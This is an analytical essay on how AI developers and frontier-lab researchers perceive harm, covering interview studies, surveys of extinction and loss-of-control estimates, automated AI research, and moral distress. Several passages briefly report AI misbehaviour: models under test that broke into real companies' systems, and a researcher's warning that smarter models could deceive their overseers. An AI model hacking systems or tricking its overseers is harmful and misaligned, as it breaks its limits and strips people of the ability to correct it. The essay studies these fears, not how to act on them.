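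Hagtvedt and colleagues call the next step imagining, in which developers work out what a surprise means by picturing the system and its distant effects in the future. In bright imagining, the system seems like magic that nobody fully understands, with vivid benefits and vague, far-off harms. In dark imagining, developers take the system apart until it looks like a machine that people can control, and the harms become specific. Harry, who worked on translation, had found his software magical. After he learned that a competitor's text generator could produce fake stories, he dug into his own algorithms until they looked to him more like a machine.

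The paper's oddest finding is that developers who could not explain their systems tended to be hopeful, while those who understood them better tended to worry. Struckman and Kupiec found nearly the reverse among signers of the pause letter, but those people were already alarmed, and GPT-4 could do far more than a chess program. Not understanding a system may strengthen whatever a person already expects of it.

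When researchers imagine good outcomes, they feel awe and the excitement of discovery, which send them back to the technical work, where they will meet more surprises of the same kind. When they imagine harm, they feel fear, anxiety and a sense of duty. Christian, who worked on self-driving vehicles, said of this duty, "It wasn't a sensation of guilt. It was more a feeling of responsibility".

Finally, the developer decides what to do about the system. Developers engaged in bright imagining considered harm but kept it separate from their own designs. They avoided certain fields, wanted a red button to switch a system off, or left the matter to ethicists and governments. They also called strongly for regulation, because clear rules would leave them free to build. A researcher's support for regulation is therefore poor evidence of fear.

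Developers who imagined the harm their systems could do treated it as a design problem. Samantha built expert knowledge into her speech-based nutritionist because she had seen how harsh comments on food diaries affected people who had trouble with eating. Alan did not want his AI game designer to replace human workers, so he made it depend on them. It had to wait perhaps a week for an artist to reply to an email, which he called "engineering slowness into the system".

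### How well the paper's own coding supports the theory

About half of the developers leaned towards bright imagining, about 30% leaned towards dark, and the rest had no dominant leaning. Most developers did some of both. An appendix to the paper lists which parts of the theory the coders found in each developer's interview. Counting these entries gives a rough check of the links between the steps.

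| Surprise from the wider world | Developers | Showed dark imagining | Brought moral issues into the design work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 45 | 42 (93%) | 31 (69%) |
| Not mentioned | 19 | 13 (68%) | 8 (42%) |

Consistent with the theory, people who described such a surprise were more likely to imagine harm and to bring it into their work. But two-thirds of those who described no such surprise also imagined harm. One of them was Harry, for whom the coders recorded no surprise of either kind, although a rival's text generator evidently troubled him. Some developers may have had surprises that never came up in an hour's conversation, and others may have learned to worry from the news or from colleagues.

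Imagining harm did not always affect the work either. Of the 55 developers who showed dark imagining, 18 did not bring moral issues into the design. The true differences may also be smaller than the table suggests. The coders read about the surprise and the worry in the same transcripts and had already begun to suspect that one caused the other, so they could easily have seen a connection that was weak or absent.

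### Ambivalence in the 2019 dissertation

*Creating Artificial Intelligence* (Hagtvedt, 2019), an earlier dissertation that analysed the same 64 interviews, starts from feelings instead of surprises. Its central concept is ambivalence, which means having positive and negative thoughts and feelings about something at the same time, in this case a developer's own AI system and what may become of it. Ambivalence differs from indifference, because both feelings may be strong, and from uncertainty, because someone can be sure that a system will do both good and harm. Jordan, who built game-design software, said that the future "brings me an equal amount of fear and excitement".

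Hagtvedt found this mixture throughout the sample and argues that people find it uncomfortable and try to reduce it. Eighteen of the 64 did so by amplifying the positive side, and they set no limits on their work. Thirteen of them concentrated on the present, telling themselves that the technology was still weak or that ethics was someone else's job. Eight dwelt on the benefits, and some did both. Bob, who developed medical AI, said of his research, "Where it will lead us, we actually do not care too much."

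The other 46 accepted that their work would probably have both good and bad effects. They pictured the bad effects in detail, which made them more worried for a time, and then set themselves limits. Henry refused to work on real-time video processing because it could guide drones. Kyle restricted a robot's speed when people were nearby. Others vetted their training data, distrusted their own good results, or would not release a system until they understood it. Once the limits were in place, their worry subsided and they enjoyed the work again, though the limits still reminded them of what could go wrong. The dissertation calls this response redistribution, because the balance between worry and enjoyment shifts but neither disappears.

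In this account, a limit partly helps the developer feel able to continue, and it can relieve worry without making a system any safer. Neither the dissertation nor the later paper measured whether the limits worked. Similarly, a researcher at a frontier company may feel better about a release because the model passed its tests, whether or not the tests made the release safer.

Jack, who worked for the supercomputer manufacturer, does not fit the pattern. He predicted that within ten years people would be unable to tell generated fakes from real footage, and that criminals would use the fakes to destabilise politics. Although he pictured the harm this concretely, the dissertation lists him among the people who set no limits. He was planning a project to make such generators much better, and said he would "probably be part of the problem".

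The two analyses also classify the same behaviour differently. The dissertation counts refusing military projects as a self-imposed limit, and 25 people restricted their choice of projects in this or a similar way. The later paper treats such a refusal as a general rule, separate from the work itself, that leaves the developer free to build, so it counts as bright imagining. This probably explains much of the gap between the 46 developers who set limits in 2019 and the roughly 30% who leaned towards dark imagining in the published version.

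A few developers fall on opposite sides in the dissertation and the paper. The dissertation treats Gary's habit of doubting his own good results as a leading example of restraint, but the paper's coders found no dark imagining in his interview. Andrew and Justin moved the other way, from setting no limits in the dissertation to bringing moral issues into their work in the paper. These changes are not necessarily mistakes, because the new categories capture something somewhat different, but they show that a developer's place in the theory depends on the analyst as well as on the interview.

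The distinction matters at a frontier company, where researchers who join a safety team are also choosing a project. In the dissertation's interpretation, that choice is a way of taking responsibility for harm, but in the paper's it could equally be a way of keeping moral questions separate from the main work of making models more capable.

### Deep Ganguli and the GPT-3 paper

Neither analysis includes a researcher known to have worked at a frontier company, so a documented case from Anthropic is a useful comparison. In May 2020 Deep Ganguli was research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. He had trained as a computational neuroscientist, according to Stanford HAI's *Deep Ganguli*. One night during lockdown he learned of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that could do things he had not thought possible. He told Hayden Field that he saw no sign in the paper's scaling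 data that progress would slow. He imagined the world in five years and saw changes too large to measure. He decided he could not just watch, and he later joined his friend Jack Clark at Anthropic to study the effects of AI on society.

Parts of this follow the theory closely. An unexpected result led Ganguli to imagine distant consequences, worry about them and feel he should do something. Adam, from the ride-hailing firm, described a similar change. He went through what he called an "existential crisis" and moved his research to AI safety, where he felt he was at least pushing towards good outcomes.

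The theory's most specific claims fit Ganguli's case less well. The surprise was technical, about what a model could do and how its abilities grew with size, and by the paper's account such surprises usually encourage bright imagining. It also came from somebody else's model, so Ganguli had no design of his own to limit. By that account, his worry would come from a broadening of context, but his context was already broad before he read about GPT-3, since anticipating the social effects of AI was part of his job at Stanford. Most importantly, he responded by going to work for a company that builds such models. That decision could reflect fear of the technology, excitement about it or both. The dissertation's idea of ambivalence, in which commitment and worry coexist, describes him better than a leaning towards one kind of imagining.

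The source also has weaknesses. Field paraphrases the story of that night without quoting Ganguli on it, and Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with the reporter throughout the office visit. Ganguli told the story more than five years later, as a long-serving Anthropic employee who knew what had happened next. A five-year forecast made in May 2020 would have ended in 2025, the year of the article. That may be a coincidence, but such details can enter a memory afterwards. The account also leaves out the time between the reading and the move. Anthropic did not exist in May 2020, and Ganguli had been there about four years by December 2025, so a year or more must have passed. Other reasons for leaving Stanford could have come up in that time.

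His later work on Clio is a better match. Clio, which he created with colleagues, groups people's conversations with Claude by topic without exposing individual users. With it, his team found people producing explicit sexual stories and a network of bots using Claude to write spam, which Anthropic's own filters had missed. These surprises came from users, and Anthropic responded by improving its detection of coordinated misuse, which is a safeguard around the model rather than a change to its design.

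### Problems in applying the theory to frontier companies

Alan could slow his game designer down because it was his. Nobody at a frontier company controls a large model in that way, since hundreds of people contribute to it and senior managers decide on its release. When Field visited, Ganguli's team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000, and most of the team wanted Anthropic to use their research more to improve its models and products. A worried member of such a team can write a memo, ask for more tests, move to another team or resign. Imagining harm could be as common at a frontier company as in the sample and still affect a model's design much less.

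None of the organisations in the sample had established practices for dealing with the consequences of AI, and Hagtvedt and colleagues say that this left developers to work out moral questions alone. Frontier companies now have safety teams, release rules and standard evaluations. These could make it easier for staff to treat harm as another department's responsibility, which would push them towards the pattern the paper associates with bright imagining. They could also have the opposite effect by regularly showing engineers evidence of misuse. The interviews cannot show which is more likely.

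The technology has changed as much as the employers. Many of the hopeful developers based their optimism on harm being remote. Doug, a professor, quoted a saying that compares such worries to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Matthew, who worked on healthcare software, did not feel very guilty about job losses because they were still small and he expected them to come slowly. Developers who saw an AI fail at a simple task concluded that it was too fallible to be dangerous and dismissed the more apocalyptic predictions as unrealistic. Those judgements were easier to defend in 2019 than after the summer of 2026, when models being tested broke into real companies' systems.

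The link between technical surprise and optimism may be a product of that period. A developer learns little about harm from a strange chess move or an unexpected grouping of drugs, but an unexpected skill at breaking into computers makes the possible harm obvious, even without contact with users. Jacob Coxon's worry, for example, came from watching the systems improve. A version of the theory that would fit both periods is that surprising results, wherever they occur, lead people to imagine harm when the results show how a system could affect others. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it.

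Memory is a problem for both analyses. The dissertation criticises earlier studies of the scientists who built nuclear weapons because they relied on recollections, which hindsight distorts. Its own interviews are better in one respect, since the developers spoke before they knew how AI would turn out. But they were still recalling the experiences that supposedly changed their minds. The interview guide also included questions for anyone whose views had changed, such as "what made you aware of these issues?" and whether particular experiences had led them to work as they did. Someone who became worried gradually, for no single reason, will probably answer by naming an event.

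Cause and effect could also run the other way. People who already worry about harm may choose projects that involve users, or seek out sociologists, and so encounter more of the surprises that the theory treats as the cause. Hagtvedt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether personal characteristics led people into applied work. In their sample, 70% of the developers who leaned towards dark imagining were academics, compared with 48% of those who leaned towards bright imagining. That difference may reflect the kind of work academics do, the kind of people who become academics, or the use of referrals to recruit the sample.

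### What a study inside a frontier company would have to find

A convincing test would follow people over time. Independent researchers would enrol whole teams, not just volunteers from safety teams. Before seeing each new model's results, every participant would write down what they expected the model to do and what consequences they foresaw. Afterwards they would record what had surprised them. To study these emotions, the dissertation recommends experience sampling, in which people answer short questions repeatedly during their work.

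Such records could contradict the theory's predictions. The same person should describe more harms, in more detail, after a surprise that involves users or outsiders than before it, with no similar rise after a purely technical surprise. Coders who do not know what surprised a participant should be able to see the change in that person's written forecasts. Company records would also have to show that people who imagined more harm went on to propose more limits, tests or delays than comparable colleagues. If proposals rose after an incident only because managers had ordered new checks, imagining harm would not explain the increase.

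Companies rarely tell all their staff about an incident at once, so a researcher could help separate cause from effect by comparing teams that read the details in the first week with similar teams that read them a month later. If the later teams were equally worried before they knew anything, the incident could not be the cause of their worry. And if the people who were more worried at the start later sought out users and reported surprises, the theory would have the order of events backwards.

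## What researchers believe is at stake

Stakes are what researchers believe could be gained or lost through their work. This includes how large an outcome would be, how likely it is, and how much they themselves would help cause or prevent it. In public, researchers usually give only the probability, as a single percentage, and two people who give the same percentage can feel very differently about what is at stake.

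Suppose three people at one company would each write on a questionnaire that there is a 10% chance AI will kill everyone, but they judge the effect of their own work differently. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. Ana trains models and believes her work raises the chance by one in a million, from 10% to 10.0001%, so her share is 8,000 expected deaths. Ben does the same job but counts his share as zero because he believes a colleague would do identical work if he left. Chloe works on safety and thinks she lowers the chance by one in a million, so she credits herself with saving 8,000 expected lives.

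Multiplication is only one way to work out someone's share of responsibility. A person may feel responsible for taking part in a dangerous project even if leaving would change nothing, and Ben's result of zero would not comfort them.

### Extinction and loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Extinction is the worst result researchers associate with it. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, published video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In his interview, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more. He called that figure "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving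 systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss.

These estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all* (2026), which collects such estimates, notes that Irving gave no time limit. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who worked on the finding about GPT-6 Astra's poor safety research, put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he also thought a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening, his overall estimate would be 35% if a slowdown would remove the danger completely and 70% if it would make no difference. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, avoided numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction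 warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Palisade's interviews cannot show how common such estimates are. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, the organisers recruited through their own contacts, the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Only one of the 12 was with someone from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, who had already left. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, whose resignation that month prompted many of the public warnings, so it was not neutral. It admits most of these limits, and they matter less to a reader who wants to know how a particular researcher thinks.

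Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Chloe takes the same position in the example, and it explains how someone can quote an appalling probability and still go to work. It also means that Nanda's peace of mind depends on a belief about his own contribution, which is even harder to check than the 10%.

Anthropic employees gave similar figures three years earlier. In July 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* after spending weeks visiting the company as it prepared to release Claude 2. One employee told Roose there was a 20% chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within ten years. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and more than one recommended Richard Rhodes's history *The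 Making of the Atomic Bomb*.

Speakers who make this comparison are mainly claiming a place among the few people whose choices changed history. The probabilities are less alike. Some of the bomb's physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations indicated that it would not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million, though Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, denied that it was ever a matter of probability. Nanda's 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The purposes differ too, since the physicists were building a weapon, whereas the disaster that Anthropic's employees feared would be an accident.

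### Automated AI research

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about a narrower subject, AI systems that contribute meaningfully to building the next frontier models. Twenty of the 25 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 of the transcripts, researchers worried that it would make every other danger worse, which one company researcher called "a superset worry". In 17, they worried that development would outrun people's ability to understand or regulate it. On this view, automated research matters mostly because it raises the probability of other disasters and shortens the time available to prevent them.

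The interviewees largely agreed on how research would be automated. Seventeen described a progression in which AI tools first speed up human programmers, then handle parts of a research project under human direction, and finally run whole cycles of research on their own. A professor in China said people would then become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them. A researcher at a frontier company likened that moment to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nobody can see.

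They disagreed about how hard it would be to get there. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas, and a PhD student argued in 2025 that current language models could not produce the rare idea that changes a field. Sixteen transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth. People mentioned computing power as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, so most of the academic sceptics doubted how fast this would happen or thought other problems were more pressing.

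Company and university researchers differed in their workplaces as well as their forecasts. Every company researcher reported regular conversations about self-improving AI, and several said their leaders encouraged them. One said academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, and a PhD student said anyone who raised it in a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. These remarks suggest that people in both places have social reasons to hold the view common around them, so it is difficult to treat either group as unbiased.

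Company researchers gave another explanation, that they had seen how fast the systems improved. A former employee recalled colleagues listing the objections people had raised two and four years earlier, all of which had turned out to be wrong. That experience is an advantage, but some interviewees pointed out that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, the agreement inside a company partly reflects who joined. Sceptics added that frontier companies answer to investors and gain by exaggerating.

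Not all researchers fit this division. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a company researcher rejected the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement, expecting gradual change that everyone could see happening.

The figure of 20 out of 25 should be discounted somewhat. The interviewers sought out some participants for their writing on self-improving AI, and asked everyone directly how worried they were about automated research compared with other risks. Field developed the themes alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have found the same ones. Claude, a model made by one of the companies under study, sorted the transcripts into the categories behind the paper's charts, including the one on how serious participants thought the risk was.

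Parts of the paper's summary also match its detailed results poorly. The summary lists concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often, but the fear that the first company or country to automate research would gain an unbeatable lead appears in only six transcripts. The summary also gives the number of participants who expected companies to keep such systems increasingly for internal use as 17 of 25, while the results section counts ten who expected this, four who expected public release and six with mixed views. Interview statements are often ambiguous, and these discrepancies may come from different ways of counting, but readers should not rely on any exact total.

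### Jobs, growth and cures

Anthropic surveyed its employees a year later, when automated research was closer. The median respondent expected AI to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. In October 2026 the company published the employees' answers alongside those of the American public. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 employees responded between 9 and 12 August, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults later that month, weighting the sample to represent the country.

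| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults or workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030 | 91% agree | 39% agree |
| Share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| AI could do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | More than half agree | About 5% agree |
| US unemployment in 2030 | Most expect more than 12% | Most expect about 8% or less |
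| Economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 17.1% a year | 5.4% a year |

An economy growing at 17.1% a year doubles in a little over four years, compared with about 32 years at 2.2%, the American growth rate of the previous year. Many employees therefore expect both the largest boom in modern history and mass unemployment. Their own jobs seem safe to them for now, since 95% thought Anthropic's headcount would grow within a year. They expect other people to bear much of the loss and their own company to be among the winners, which could trouble even someone who never thinks about extinction.

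TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of both Anthropic employees and the public thought existing AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten employees expected AI to do this on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of employees thought so about any task.

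Familiarity with AI explains part of the gap. When the survey listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, 28% of Americans who had never used AI thought it would manage at least seven of them by 2030. The figure was 56% among those who used it regularly at work and 96% among Anthropic's staff. The remaining 40-point difference could come from staff's access to unreleased models, from recruitment or from shared belief, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, so its employees' views may preview what everyone else will experience. That is plausible for a software firm, but less so for a hospital or a building site.

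The survey has other limits. Anthropic already had more than 2,000 employees in late 2025, so fewer than two-thirds can have answered. TecnoAndroid points out that the company sells Claude in a market where its value depends largely on what people expect AI to do. The reported results cover capability, work and growth, not catastrophe, so they don't show how many Anthropic employees share Nanda's estimate.

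The ability to make Nobel-level discoveries could also cause harm, because the skill that finds a cure could help someone design a pathogen. Researchers in general still expect large benefits. In the survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers discussed next, fewer than 1% agreed that AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, and respondents most wanted governments to put money into healthcare and education.

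### Why surveys of researchers give such different pictures

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, when asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. The University College London team emailed 99,516 people whose names appeared on AI papers in an online repository, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys from June and July 2024.

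That result seems to contradict the AI Impacts survey, in which researchers estimate a probability. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports the survey's latest round, from December 2024. Asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median researcher answered 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%.

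The difference lies largely in the questions. Asked an open question about one worry, someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still write "deepfakes", because they are already causing harm. In a closed question about catastrophe, everyone has to give it a number. The AI Impacts survey in Portfolio's article is a good test of this explanation, since it also asked how concerning various outcomes were. In that survey, 83% of researchers rated the easier spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The same researchers gave extinction a median chance of 10%, but like the London respondents, they worried more widely about misinformation.

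The London figure is also smaller because of how the answers were coded. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with separate labels for catastrophe, "alignment and control" (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). AI Impacts covers disempowerment and extinction in a single question. The three London categories together account for at most 8.4%, and probably less, because one answer could carry up to three labels. Even at 8.4%, these fears would be much less common than worries about how people will use AI.

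The samples also differ, though we can learn little about frontier companies from either. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% worked in industry or government. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because their employers now publish less in the conferences and journals it recruits from. Both response rates were low. For the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started it, but the 4,260 people they analysed were about 4.3% of those they emailed. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, about 10%.

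| Source | When people answered | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | The one thing that most worries them | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts survey, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 authors at leading venues | Probability of extinction or similar loss of power | Median of 10% |
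| Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | 25 invited researchers | How automated research compares with other risks | 20 put it among the most severe and urgent |

All three predate the incidents of summer 2026. The only later survey of researchers here is weak. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 published researchers online in the first nine days of October 2026. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, but most saw greater danger in how people would use AI. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

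Each side has criticised the other's approach. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that requests for probabilities treat researchers as if they had special access to the future and hide how uncertain and divided they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar complaint about the wording of the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Katja Grace, who has led the surveys since 2016, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it. The critics are right that a 10% estimate is not a measurement. But the open-ended question is also framed in a way that limits the answers, because it asks people for their worst worry and not whether they would dismiss the danger if someone raised it.

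The London survey is more useful for the stakes that get less attention than extinction. Concentration of power was the main worry of 3.9% of respondents, and most thought industry had too much influence over the direction of research. They were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for medicine. Few gave war or international rivalry as their main worry, although some answers about malicious use mentioned armed forces. People may object strongly to a use of AI without expecting it to be the worst outcome, as Henry did when he refused to work on video processing that could guide drones.

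Nearly a quarter of respondents named misuse or careless use, dangers that come from the people who use AI rather than those who make it. Yet two-thirds agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Some respondents evidently held both views, and a person who does will find it difficult to say how much of the harm they are responsible for.

Ambivalence, in the sense Hagtvedt used, was also common in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite. In that survey, 40.9% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public.

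### The objection that the alarm is marketing

Roose's 2023 article mentioned sceptics who suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their products to advertise how powerful the products were. Another objection is that the fear is sincere but sustained by recruitment and agreement among colleagues. The two objections need different replies, because researchers can be sincere and still have picked up a mistaken belief from their colleagues.

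The best evidence that researchers' warnings are not marketing is what the speakers give up. When Coxon resigned after three years of training models, he accused both of his employers of acting irresponsibly. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post quoted by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He added that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check the private remarks, and a departure can also bring attention (the post drew 24 million views). Still, a company would be unlikely to promote itself through accusations of its own recklessness, and Anthropic lost a researcher over the issue.

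Current employees have also contradicted their managers. At least 24 people at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that researchers could not control the most advanced models, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026). Some added that executives were out of touch with the scale of the risk. One researcher predicted that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The sources were anonymous, so they risked less than Coxon, and readers cannot tell which teams they came from. But they were criticizing their own companies' leaders, which is poor publicity for either firm. Some Anthropic investors reportedly want Dario Amodei to talk less about doom, which also suggests that such warnings are bad publicity.

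Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher, was more cautious in the Palisade interviews, where she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Her candour doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Safety researchers in particular have a professional reason to think the danger is serious, since their jobs exist because of it.

Defenders of the warnings also point to securities filings, where companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to their business. A company can be sued for knowingly misleading investors in a filing, while an interview carries no such penalty. Microsoft's annual report for 2018 warned that AI algorithms might be flawed and that data sets might contain bias. This evidence is limited because shareholders sue over risks that a company left out, rarely over those it included, so lawyers have good reason to list remote risks beside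 likely ones. A warning in a filing shows that lawyers thought the risk worth disclosing, but it gives no probability and doesn't show what the engineers think.

Researchers at AI companies disagree about what is at stake. In the Field interviews, one company researcher expected gradual change. Another, sceptical of fixed limits, suggested that the companies might automate AI research and find it "not that big of a deal". In the London survey, researchers at firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and to say that the public worries too much about AI. However, most of those firms were probably not frontier companies, and the more alarmed employees may have been too busy to take the survey.

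None of this settles the charge of group belief. People have given up careers for false ideas before, so resignations are good evidence that researchers are sincere but weak evidence that they are right. In the London survey, researchers who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They may have followed an argument to its conclusion, or they may have accepted a set of ideas together. The sociologists who ran the survey suspect that distance from the technology makes people more certain about it, in line with the certainty trough, but their data do not separate researchers by how close they are to frontier models.

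Some of the group's expectations can soon be tested. Nine in ten Anthropic employees expect AI to run a scientific study on its own by 2027, while most of the public does not. If the employees are right, outsiders will have more reason to trust their forecasts of what AI will be able to do. But their estimates of the risk of extinction also depend on their judgement of whether people could control systems that capable, which a correct forecast about scientific studies would not test.

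## Moral strain and how it differs from stress and burnout

Moral strain is the umbrella term for distress that comes from a conflict between people's work and their moral views. Researchers who expect no catastrophe may still feel it over their company's military contract. Staff and reporters often call moral strain stress or burnout, but those can have quite different causes and remedies. A month off may cure exhaustion, but someone who thinks the company is doing wrong will still face that conflict when they return.

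### Telling the terms apart

The philosopher Andrew Jameton described moral distress among nurses in 1984. He wrote that a nurse suffers it when she knows the right course but "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible" to follow it. For example, a nurse might be sure that another operation would only prolong a patient's suffering but still have to assist the surgeon who ordered it. Jameton set aside moral dilemmas, in which people cannot tell which course is right. He thought that talk of dilemmas softened the criticism that hospitals and senior colleagues deserved.

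This difference is easy to miss at an AI company. If an engineer is sure a release should wait and her managers overrule her, she is in moral distress. An engineer who cannot decide whether staying or resigning would do more good faces a dilemma, though she may be just as unhappy.

VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025), in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, use a wider definition that covers both engineers. They define moral distress as any distress that arises because a personal experience threatens someone's sense that they, other people, institutions or a higher power are good, or their beliefs about right and wrong. Moral injury is moral distress that persists, continuously or in recurring episodes. The triggering experience can be a new understanding of an old event, so researchers could be proud of a system for years and suffer a moral injury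 only when they learn how people have used it.

The definition is so broad that an earthquake could cause a moral injury if it destroyed someone's faith in the goodness of God. VanderWeele and colleagues also quote an earlier, stricter consensus definition, which describes a trauma-related syndrome that follows either inhumane acts that hurt or kill people, or betrayal by trusted people in authority. Many AI researchers' complaints would meet the new definition but not the old one.

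Burnout is a state of physical and emotional exhaustion. Beadle, Walecka and colleagues (2024), in *Triggers and factors associated with moral distress and moral injury*, reviewed 49 studies of health and social care workers. They point out that moral injury can lead to burnout, but that burnout can also have causes unrelated to morality. An engineer working on payroll software, for example, can burn out without facing a moral conflict. They also distinguish moral injury, which relates to acts that violate a person's deeply held morals, from post-traumatic stress disorder, which relates to actual or threatened death or serious injury.

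Anxiety about the future concerns something that may happen, and people can feel it without anyone having done wrong. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei told the podcast Hard Fork that writing code well was part of his identity, and that the thought of systems doing it better had shaken him. This is closer to grief over a lost skill than to moral strain. Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee quoted in Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Pham was expressing fear, but the quote doesn't show whether Pham felt any responsibility for the threat.

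Guilt is the feeling of having broken one's own moral standard. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, compared guilt to a smoke detector on the 80,000 Hours careers podcast and said people should check whether they have really done wrong. Researchers usually treat guilt and shame as the core effects of moral injury, but a person can also feel guilty for only an afternoon, or about something harmless.

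| Term | What troubles the person | Question that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Moral distress, in Jameton's sense | An obstacle to doing what they judge right | Would removing the obstacle end the distress? |
| Moral injury | Damage to their belief in their own goodness, other people's or an institution's | Has the distress lasted, or does it keep coming back? |
| Burnout | Exhaustion from work | Would rest or a lighter workload cure it, whatever the work was for? |
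| Anxiety about the future | Something that may happen | Would they feel the same if they had no part in causing it? |
| Guilt | Their own conduct | Do they believe that they did wrong? |

The same person can answer yes to several of these questions. The table is most useful as a list of what a reporter or researcher would have to ask before choosing a label.

### The Financial Times investigation

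In September 2026 the Financial Times published an investigation into distress among AI workers, *AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society*. Some of its most concrete findings concern the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a government body, not a company. *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that several AISI staff went on sick leave because of stress. *Співробітники провідних ШІ-компаній звільняються та йдуть на лікарняні*, a summary by the Ukrainian news site Babel, adds that they were receiving psychological help.

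The newspaper's sources gave two explanations. One was the tight schedule for testing unreleased models, which four other people raised. The other was fear of the models themselves. A former employee said that specialists in hacking and biochemistry were especially worried by the models' latest jump in ability, including the ability to design viruses unlike any in nature.

A former AISI employee suggested a third cause: the conviction that one is working on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and management style. If so, some of the harm comes from how managers and colleagues behave when they believe the stakes are enormous, and staff could suffer from it even if the danger turned out to be small.

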